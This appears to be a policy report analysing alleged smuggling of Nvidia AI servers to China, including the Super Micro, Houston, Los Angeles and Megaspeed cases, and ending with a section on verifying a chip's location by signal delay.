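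A more rigorous audit followed in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China, and the defendants had filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers that looked like Super Micro's machines. Gerut reports that Sun planned for about 100 workers, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. The Super Micro employee assigned to the inspection was allegedly elsewhere at the time, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days, prosecutors say.

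Counting the machines could not show whether they worked. An inspector who switched on a random sample would have found that they did nothing. The auditors could also have asked why the servers were in warehouses. Running 2,107 eight-chip H100 servers takes about 21 megawatts, so a company that was using them could have produced a very large electricity bill. Idle servers aren't proof of fraud, because data centres often open late and the servers have to be stored until then. But AI chips lose value quickly as new generations come out, and a buyer with a good reason for storing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth should be able to give it.

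An auditor could also have checked Super Micro's sales records. At $270,000 each, 2,107 servers would have cost $569 million, and even at $500,000 each, $1.05 billion. Company-1 spent $2.5 billion over the two years. Some of those purchases may have come after August, and the company may have declared other servers at other sites, so the gap alone doesn't show that any were missing. But with a list of deliveries, the auditor could have asked where the rest were.

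In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer to carry out an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location given in the paperwork. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for the visit, and that surveillance cameras filmed them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection Sun allegedly called himself "Michael" and answered the officer's questions as though he worked for Company-1's law firm.

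In this case, the label was the false record. A serial number on a sticker identifies a server only while the sticker stays on it. Reading the number from the electronics of a working machine is a better test, and a chip designed to prove its identity cryptographically would allow a stronger one. Neither test works on a machine that does not turn on, but an inspector who asks for 2,107 working servers and finds none can conclude that the real ones are missing.

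The inspections also had a weakness that better technology would not fix. Liaw's job was to increase sales, and he allegedly had enough influence to get the compliance team's holds lifted. The team's suspicions stayed inside a company that was earning a great deal from the customer. If sellers had to tell BIS about every hold on a large order of AI servers, including who lifted it and why, a sales executive could no longer get one lifted without BIS knowing. But this requirement would probably discourage compliance staff from placing holds, and BIS would probably receive many reports about honest customers whose paperwork was merely late.

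### Where the defendants stand

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The three counts that the Department of Justice announced in March did not include obstruction. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the plea. Defendants normally agree terms before pleading, so the date may refer to a later filing. Sun is under home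 detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware reported that his trial would start on 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes reported in December that he was due in court on 3 May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The main charge against each man carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

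Sun's plea establishes his own guilt but not Liaw's. The case against Liaw will probably depend on what he knew, since export violations are crimes only if they are wilful. Some of the published messages could be innocent. A salesman who trusted his customer might have urged it to order before a deadline and been delighted when it passed an audit. Others are harder to explain. Prosecutors say that in August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement about arrests for chip smuggling, and that Liaw replied with a row of sobbing emojis and carried on. They also say that the defendants used encrypted apps to discuss where in China the servers should go. If Sun testifies, he could tell a jury what the messages meant, although the defence can point out that he stands to gain a lighter sentence.

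Super Micro is not a defendant. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of the company's policies and an attempt to evade its controls. The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and dropped Sun as a contractor. Liaw then resigned from the board. Charles Liang, the chief executive, said the three had deceived the company. In August, the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Shareholders have sued, accusing Super Micro of concealing how much it depended on illicit sales to China. Prosecutors in Taiwan have brought their own case over Nvidia B300 servers.

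### Cases in Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles

Other prosecutions involve less money and much simpler deceptions. In Tampa, Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with using a company called Janford Realtor to buy AI chips for China. Maruccia reports that the charges covered hundreds of Nvidia chips and ten HP supercomputers. The deception was about the customer's identity. Janford was supposedly a property business, but prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal. Anyone who asked why an estate agent needed data-centre chips, or checked whether it had ever handled a sale, would have had good reason to stop the order.

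But one of the four accused was a vendor, who allegedly received $2 million from Janford. A know-your-customer check doesn't help if the seller is part of the scheme. The banks were in a better position to detect it, because the money for the chips reportedly came by wire transfer from China.

In the Houston investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The US attorney there called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu founded the company in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began buying H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. It used a vacant office suite and a fake address. Over about seven months, it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips and paid $53 million.

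Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, and he travelled to North Carolina to inspect them, so the supplier had probably met him. It would have learned more by visiting the office. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets, funded by more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China. Some of this money came from a Hong Kong logistics company. A supplier or bank that compared the size of the business with its payments would have seen the problem.

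The shipping papers also falsely described the goods as adapter modules, adapter cards or computer servers, and did not show that the shipments needed a licence. Customs officers could have discovered this by opening a box, but they can open only a small share of what leaves a country. About $50 million worth of chips reached China before agents stopped the rest.

Two more men face charges in the same operation. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. A freight company could have discovered this by looking up the brand, but few have any reason to check. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Benlin Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips and told them not to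 reveal that the goods were going to China. Both men were in custody in December 2025.

The Los Angeles case is the newest. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026 with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024. The buyers allegedly included the Chinese government. The end users and destinations in the records were allegedly false. Lui allegedly exported the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, when exports there did not require a licence, and then sent them on to China. No court has ruled on the charges.

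In that case the paperwork could look valid when the servers left California, because the first part of the journey was real. Only a check after arrival could have shown whether the servers stayed there. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for Malaysia and Singapore, so an official would at least see the name of the supposed end user before shipment. But an official who relies on the exporter's documents can be misled by them, just as a seller can.

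### How much do prosecutors miss?

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from a 2025 paper by Grunewald and Fist, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Their middle estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They had no official count, so they relied largely on press reports about smugglers and their deals, and on judgements about how much those reports leave out.

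The prosecutions provide a rough comparison. The table converts the sums in the charges into chips at the same price as before, $33,750 per H100. It leaves out Janford because press reports give the number of chips but not their total value.

| | Period | Value | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1, all purchases from Super Micro | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 74,000 |
| Company-1, diversion with a stated value | April–May 2025 | at least $510 million | 15,000 |
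| Lui, alleged smuggling | 2023–2024 | more than $300 million | 8,900 |
| Hsu, bought or sought | October 2024–May 2025 | $160.8 million | 4,800 |
| Hsu, reached China | October 2024–May 2025 | about $50 million | 1,500 |
| CNAS middle estimate | 2024 | $4.7 billion | 140,000 |

The amounts that prosecutors specifically say reached China in the Super Micro, Lui and Hsu cases total $860 million, or about 25,000 chips. That is less than a fifth of the CNAS estimate for 2024 alone, even though the cases cover more than two years. If every server that Company-1 bought went to China, the total rises to about 84,000 chips, still well below the estimate. So if CNAS is roughly right, most smuggling has not led to American charges.

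The cases also make the bottom of the CNAS range, 10,000 chips, hard to believe. Company-1 spent enough in Super Micro's 2024 financial year, which ended that June, to buy about 3,000 H100s. Half of Lui's alleged total would add about 4,400. If the charges are true and most of those servers went to China, these two routes carried over 7,000 chips in roughly one year, and a total of 10,000 would leave fewer than 3,000 for everyone else. The defendants may have diverted more than 10,000 chips in the three weeks in spring 2025 alone, but that pace can't be used to estimate an annual rate because they were allegedly rushing to beat a deadline. The prosecutions are much less useful for judging the top of the range.

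One can't estimate total smuggling by scaling up from the prosecuted cases, because investigators don't catch smugglers at random. Suppose that 1,000 people each smuggle one server and 10 organisations each smuggle 1,000. If investigators catch 1 percent of the individuals and half of the organisations, the courts will see ten small cases and five large ones. Someone with only the court records would conclude that a third of smugglers were large organisations, when the true share was about 1 percent. Nobody knows the real chances of being caught, but they are probably much higher for large schemes, which involve more people, payments and messages.

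A connection to the United States also makes prosecution more likely. Liaw, Hsu and Lui all lived there, and Company-1's payments passed through banks in New York. If everyone involved in a scheme stayed in Asia, prosecutors might have nobody to arrest. Even in the Super Micro case, they have not been able to arrest Chang.

Investigations also take years. The alleged Super Micro conspiracy began around October 2023, and the charges came 29 months later. Gong's alleged conspiracy began in November 2023, about two years before his arrest, according to a sworn complaint from the Department of Justice (2025). Lui's last alleged shipments were in 2024. Smuggling that began in 2026 may therefore not reach court until 2028, so a lull in new cases would be weak evidence that smuggling had slowed. Prosecutors in Manhattan are investigating whether entities linked to Alice Huang, formerly of the company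 Megaspeed, helped smuggle Super Micro products, but such investigations can end without charges (The Straits Times, *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*).

The same bias affects what the cases show about smuggling methods. The hair dryers and shuttle buses are known publicly because someone filmed them or mentioned them in a message that investigators obtained. More careful smugglers may use the same methods and leave less evidence, or use methods that no indictment has described. Controls designed only around the prosecuted cases may therefore miss them, although the deceptions in those cases were simple enough that basic checks would probably stop many people.

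### Buying only a few servers

These prosecutions all concern China, but an older Super Micro case concerns Iran. Between September 2001 and March 2003, the company made six unlicensed exports of servers, motherboards and computer cases to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. BIS alleged that a senior sales director knew, or had reason to know, about the embargo. Gerut reports that Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements to three government departments. It also set up an in-house export control programme. None of its founders faced charges. The equipment was ordinary by today's standards, but the case is direct evidence that a sanctioned state obtained American servers through a distributor in a third country, without a scheme on the scale of Company-1's.

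A front company would serve a small buyer at least as well as a large one. An order for hundreds of chips looks absurd for a company in Janford's supposed business, but many engineering firms, clinics and universities have a plausible use for one AI server. The payment would also be less conspicuous, because businesses routinely receive a few hundred thousand dollars from abroad, whereas $50 million sent to a dormant company is unusual. Vague shipping descriptions and false labels also work for small consignments, and may work better because there are fewer boxes to open.

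Authorities sometimes stop small shipments. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents in Atlanta held 32 of Hsu's chips, the contents of four servers. But Hsu had been shipping chips for months and agents may already have been watching him, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a shipment of the same size from a smuggler they didn't know about.

A buyer of one server would not need the most elaborate parts of the Super Micro scheme. Its alleged organisers needed dummy servers, false leases and a friendly auditor because Company-1 had become one of the manufacturer's biggest customers and its orders attracted attention. A buyer of one server would probably never face an audit, and BIS, with few officers abroad, has little reason to visit. Better inspections of large customers would therefore do almost nothing to stop this kind of purchase. Checking every buyer's identity and business,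 whatever the size of the order, would do more, but it would delay a great many legitimate small sales.

Savov, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who said that even sales of older products on the secondary market face "strict scrutiny and review". That is hard to reconcile with the Chinese marketplace listings that Grunewald and Fist found, unless nearly all of them were fakes. The spokesperson also pointed out that millions of controlled chips are in use in businesses, homes and schools. Nvidia cannot realistically track each one through every private resale.

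A small buyer may not have to deceive an American seller. Once a server has reached China in an unmarked box, its new owner can resell it, and the smugglers have little control over where it goes. Foshan Runli's advertisements to Russian customers suggest that this resale trade may already exist. If so, a large smuggling route to China also supplies smaller and more dangerous buyers, and closing it would make chips scarcer and more expensive for those buyers, even if investigators never identified them.

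## Megaspeed and what its supplier knew

In the Super Micro case, people inside the seller allegedly helped the buyer fool the inspectors. Nobody has alleged such a plot in the case of Megaspeed International, where the question is how much a chip designer can learn about a major customer. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Within about two years it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it obeys US export controls. As of 4 December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against it, and nobody had publicly proved that it diverted any chips.

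### What the different totals count

Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming group. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Megaspeed nhập ít nhất 4,6 tỷ USD thiết bị Nvidia*, which draws on Singapore's company register and earlier press coverage, reports that the unit dates from 2015 and split from the group in March 2023. That was five months after the United States first restricted AI chips for China. Megaspeed passed to a British Virgin Islands company run by Alice Huang, who became its public face. That November, she sold it to a Singapore company owned by Tan Yong Pong. Official records list Tan as chief executive, but American officials give Huang that title in their account of an inspection in June 2025. At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had about $6 million in cash.

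Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases differ mainly because they cover different things. An October 2025 New York Times investigation, reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, put the purchases of its Malaysian subsidiary at nearly $2 billion. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that the whole group imported between 2023 and November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Báo Hà Tĩnh traces this figure to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and puts the number of chips at about 136,000, more than half of them from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

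NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* says the Financial Times found the same total, $4.6 billion, in records of hardware that the Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported from one American server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. If one subsidiary bought that much from one supplier in a year, the group's total was probably higher. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years.

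The largest figure, $13.3 billion, is the total value of contracts. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* reports that Reuters found it in internal Megaspeed documents covering 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. Two of the biggest entries, together worth $3.64 billion, amended an existing agreement to provide computing services to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Much of the total may therefore be money that customers promised Megaspeed for the use of chips, so subtracting the imports from it would not show how much hardware is missing.

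The contracts also suggest an innocent explanation for Megaspeed's growth. Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad until the November 2026 rule, so a small company could have paid for huge purchases with its customers' deposits and kept every chip in Southeast Asia. The documents don't identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China.

### The inspections and the no-sell list

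The Commerce Department says its monitoring picked up suspicious activity in 2024, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. That September, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. An Arabic summary of the New York Times investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, reports that Nvidia equipment there was still in its original boxes. American officials worried that it might be shipped elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to the authorities in Singapore and Malaysia, and to Nvidia.

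Nvidia was checking other customers in the region at about this time. Fortune (2025) cites a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit buyers in Southeast Asia and check that those buyers still had their servers. Yet Megaspeed made most of its Nvidia purchases after the BIS visit. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, it completed them in the six weeks before a licence requirement for the region was due to begin on 15 May 2025. The alleged Super Micro conspirators were rushing to beat the same deadline. The Trump administration then dropped the requirement.

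In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that in June Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

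Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explained the no-sell decision to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that data centres often keep servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed wanted to hide some of the boxes from it, according to his testimony in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. The government's request for records a month earlier may also have influenced the decision.

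### Seventeen months until the blacklisting

The no-sell list does not seem to have ended the deliveries. Crypto News Navigator, relaying a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation, reports that another batch of Blackwell chips had arrived the month before. Some late arrivals could have come from earlier orders, but Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Megaspeed kept buying. He also asks whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and an Indonesian subsidiary. His comments appear in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the partisan conservative site RedState. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it blocked Megaspeed and one subsidiary in 2025, and that it refuses to approve a server maker's sale if the maker identifies Megaspeed as the buyer. This kind of ban does not stop orders placed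 under another company's name.

In public, Nvidia continued to vouch for Megaspeed. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said Megaspeed ran a small commercial cloud and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's chips "are where they are supposed to be". By then, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for five months, partly because Megaspeed would not let it look in all the boxes.

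Bloomberg's investigation cast doubt on that assurance. According to a repost by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in Megaspeed's data centres, but the customs data implied more than 68,000. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses, but would not say whether the chips stored there accounted for the difference. In mid-December Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again.

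Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 13 months after Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about the company. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that Commerce controlled the decision. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce. RedState, citing the New York Times, also reports that at some point after Teter contacted Commerce's agents in August 2025, the Justice Department asked them to pause their work. Commerce says that its agents followed procedure.

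Commerce may have delayed listing Megaspeed partly for a reason unrelated to Nvidia, a general reluctance to use the list during talks with China. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025 and had also held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

The listing covers seven companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS will presume denial when it reviews applications to supply them. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. McGuire argues that the listing will do little because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and Commerce left out Footnote 4, a provision that extends US control to more foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists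 Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That claim seems right for the newest chips, but omitting Footnote 4 could still matter for slower ones.

### What nobody put together

Several organisations had part of the evidence well before the blacklisting.

| | What it knew, and when | What it seems to have lacked |
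|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Suspicious activity, in 2024; boxed equipment in Malaysia, in September 2024 | Nvidia's sales records, at least until it asked for them in May 2025 |
| Nvidia | Commerce's concerns, after the September 2024 visit; Megaspeed's refusal to open some boxes, by June 2025 | A complete count of the machines, at least until December 2025 |
| Aivres, a server maker | Its own deliveries to Megaspeed, as it made them | The results of the government's and Nvidia's inspections |
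| Singapore and Malaysia | Commerce's concerns, after the September 2024 visit; company and customs records throughout | Full American help in tracing the servers, according to two sources cited by RedState |

Aivres is a Californian company whose parent is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US blacklisted in March 2023 for allegedly helping China's military. The Financial Times reports that Nvidia checked Aivres, found that it met the compliance rules and kept supplying it. Nvidia says it has since restricted those sales.

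The Financial Times also describes how Nvidia vets customers that want to buy at scale from server makers. The server maker must show that the customer has three years of corporate records and is not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. Megaspeed's chip rental business was new in 2023, but the company behind it was eight years old, so its age was little evidence of experience in running data centres. It would have been more useful to compare its $6 million in cash with the size of its orders and then ask where the money came from.

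The most valuable comparison was between the number of chips that entered Malaysia and Indonesia and the number that could be found there. Customs had the import records, and Nvidia's staff had seen the data centres. Journalists made this comparison in December 2025, partly with trade data that anyone can buy. Commerce could have made it a year earlier for the chips that had arrived by then, and could have asked Megaspeed about a specific number of machines.

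The landlords' power contracts were another useful record. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres ended Megaspeed's contract at a Malaysian site and gave 68.4 megawatts of its power capacity to another customer. At about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, that could power roughly 55,000 chips, or 40 percent of Megaspeed's estimated imports. Blackwell chips need more power, so the site could have run fewer of them. Megaspeed had other sites, and the gap does not prove smuggling. But a supplier that added up Megaspeed's power contracts would have known how many chips Megaspeed could use, and could have asked why it wanted more.

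Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found rows of server racks without their chips, NDTV reports. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the processors had gone to China through several countries. The sources may be right, but the empty racks show only that the chips were somewhere else. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Serial numbers would be much better evidence. If an investigator used them to match a chip in Shanghai to a Megaspeed delivery, it would be hard to deny that the chip had been diverted, although someone other than Megaspeed might have moved it.

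Even if Nvidia found nearly all of the chips, the rest would be enough for a smaller buyer. Nvidia has not said what it meant by "substantially" all. If it had found 99 percent of 136,000 chips, about 1,360 would still be missing, nearly enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 in 90 days.

### What Huang and Teter told Congress

House members questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026 and Teter the next day. At the start of the week, Huang said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". By the public Senate hearing on 3 December, he was saying he wanted "to get to the bottom of this" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang vows to 'get to the bottom' of chip diversion*). He told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating.

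Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a complicated supply chain and said the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Senators reminded him that in November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" to China. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips. Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors, and he answered that his statements were truthful.

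Huang also testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". He said he could not recall when he found out about the no-sell decision, and that he had learned the details behind it only that week. This is surprising because the decision cut off Nvidia's largest customer in the region, which the government was investigating at the time.

Huang and Teter gave different accounts of who was responsible. The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, Huang repeatedly named Teter as the person who made decisions about Megaspeed and dealt with US officials. The newspaper describes compliance as part of Teter's job, but lawmakers say Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Both men spoke behind closed doors, so the public has only the lawmakers' summaries. "In charge"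 could mean running the compliance team or having the final say over it. If neither man thought compliance was his responsibility, that could help explain why a 2024 warning from Commerce did not stop the purchases of spring 2025.

Jensen Huang also had a conflict of interest. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, which he did not report to Nvidia's board or to the government while her company was buying billions of dollars of chips. Lawmakers say Teter also told them that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job at Nvidia and did not get one. No public evidence shows that the relationship changed a decision about Megaspeed, and Nvidia did stop selling to the company. But an Nvidia employee with doubts about Megaspeed would have had to raise them in a company whose chief executive was close to Megaspeed's head.

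### Could Nvidia have found out?

KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Huang's written statement, in which he argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem is too complex. He is right about what happens after a sale, since Nvidia can't search a warehouse without the owner's permission, read customs files at will or seize a server.

Jensen Huang's phrase "our customers' customers' customer" is misleading when applied to Megaspeed. Megaspeed bought from a server maker that bought from Nvidia, so it was Nvidia's customer's customer. It advertised itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner. Jensen Huang met Alice Huang and other large Asian customers in Taipei in June 2024, when Megaspeed was preparing to spend about $2 billion on Nvidia technology. Nvidia could refuse to approve a server maker's sale to Megaspeed, and it sent staff to Megaspeed's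 buildings. But it could not see who, if anyone, received the chips from Megaspeed.

A server maker can sometimes know even more about who will use the chips. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Aivres helped Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, win a Shanghai start-up as a client before selling Indosat servers with about 2,300 Blackwell chips. Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement complied with the export rules. If the report is right, Aivres knew who would use the chips before it delivered them. Nvidia could have required that information before supplying the chips.

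Nvidia's critics say that it could have found out whether its chips were being diverted, but had a reason not to. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". The accusation matters legally because the export rules' definition of knowledge does not require certainty. Boxed chips, Chinese origins, sudden wealth and a refused inspection are warning signs. None of them proves diversion, and together they may not make it highly probable, but Nvidia had to resolve them before selling more chips.

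The evidence that Nvidia had the means is stronger than the evidence about its motives. Its sales to Megaspeed gave it a reason to avoid awkward questions, but probably not a decisive one, because its best chips have often been scarce and it could have sold many of them to other buyers. It had more to lose in Washington. Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) describes Huang meeting President Trump and Republican senators in December 2025 to argue for selling competitive chips to China. Confirmation that Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia had diverted chips would have strengthened the case for tighter controls everywhere. Nvidia therefore had reason to say it had found no evidence of diversion and to avoid searching so thoroughly that it might find some.

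Nvidia did visit the sites, try to open boxes and stop approving sales, which was probably more than the law required. Its worst failures came afterwards. The decision to stop sales protected Nvidia from further orders but did nothing to locate the chips Megaspeed already had, and Nvidia then told the public they were in the right place before it had accounted for all of them. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but an anonymous source told NPR that investigators do not regard the company as a target.

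### Nvidia's new compliance officers

Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on 17 November 2026, five days after Huang resigned over the affair. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the committee, and two other directors, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri, sit on it. It will hire outside experts and meet at least four times a year, and Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams will report to it as well as to the chief executive. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after President Trump intervened.

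Nvidia then created two positions, chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny* reports that the compliance officer will answer directly to the board but that Huang will also oversee the position. Adrian Balfour, a compliance adviser, calls this arrangement perfectly normal. According to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*, Huang also told the Senate that the chief security officer will now report directly to him. Nvidia has begun requiring customers to use its chip-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Members of both parties want to pass bills such as the Chip Security Act before the end of the year.

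The new structure should at least make it clear who is responsible for compliance, but it is less clear whether they can stop a sale. Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation* reports that Nvidia did not immediately say whether the committee could halt a sale that compliance staff had flagged, or could only refer it upwards. In the Super Micro case, a sales executive allegedly got his compliance team's holds lifted, so Nvidia's compliance officer will need the power to keep a hold in place even if the chief executive, who supervises the officer, wants it lifted.

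Megaspeed reportedly did most of its buying in six weeks. A committee that meets every three months could miss an entire buying spree of that length unless someone calls an extra meeting. The committee will almost certainly never discuss an order for a single server, so only the staff who process that order are likely to question it.

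## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A seller can refuse an order but can't see where the server goes after delivery. Timing a signal is one way to check a chip's location remotely. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near that computer. Researchers first developed such methods largely to check where cloud companies kept their customers' data. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) applied them to chip smuggling.

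### From a signed reply to a distance

The check requires a landmark, a server whose position the verifier knows and trusts, and a chip that holds a secret key. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature. The landmark then checks the signature against the chip's public key and measures how long the exchange took.

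The random number stops the owner from recording an answer in one country and replaying it from another. The signature stops a different machine from answering in the chip's place. A computer near the landmark could receive the number and forward it to a chip far away, but the distant chip would still have to sign it, and the time measured at the landmark would include the trip to that chip and back.

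Nvidia's recent chips already have suitable keys. Edgeless Systems, a security software company, says that every H100 has a unique private key burned into its fuses during production, and that Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia says that its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, has a "root of trust" on the die, a protected component that the chip's other security checks rely on. An AI chip usually can't manage a network connection alone, so the server's ordinary processor has to relay its messages. An unsigned design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that this processor must never be able to copy the key or produce signatures itself.

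Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in km = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200

A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a Singapore landmark over fibre. If an owner says a chip is in Singapore, a 5-millisecond reply to that landmark rules out Shenzhen.

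Radio waves and laser light travel through open air or space at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A verifier concerned about such links can use this higher speed, which gives the times in the last column.

| Landmark | Forbidden place | Approximate distance | Fastest reply by fibre | Fastest reply at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Dubai | Coast of Iran | 150 km | 1.5 ms | 1 ms |
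| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Seoul | North Korean border | 40 km | 0.4 ms | 0.3 ms |

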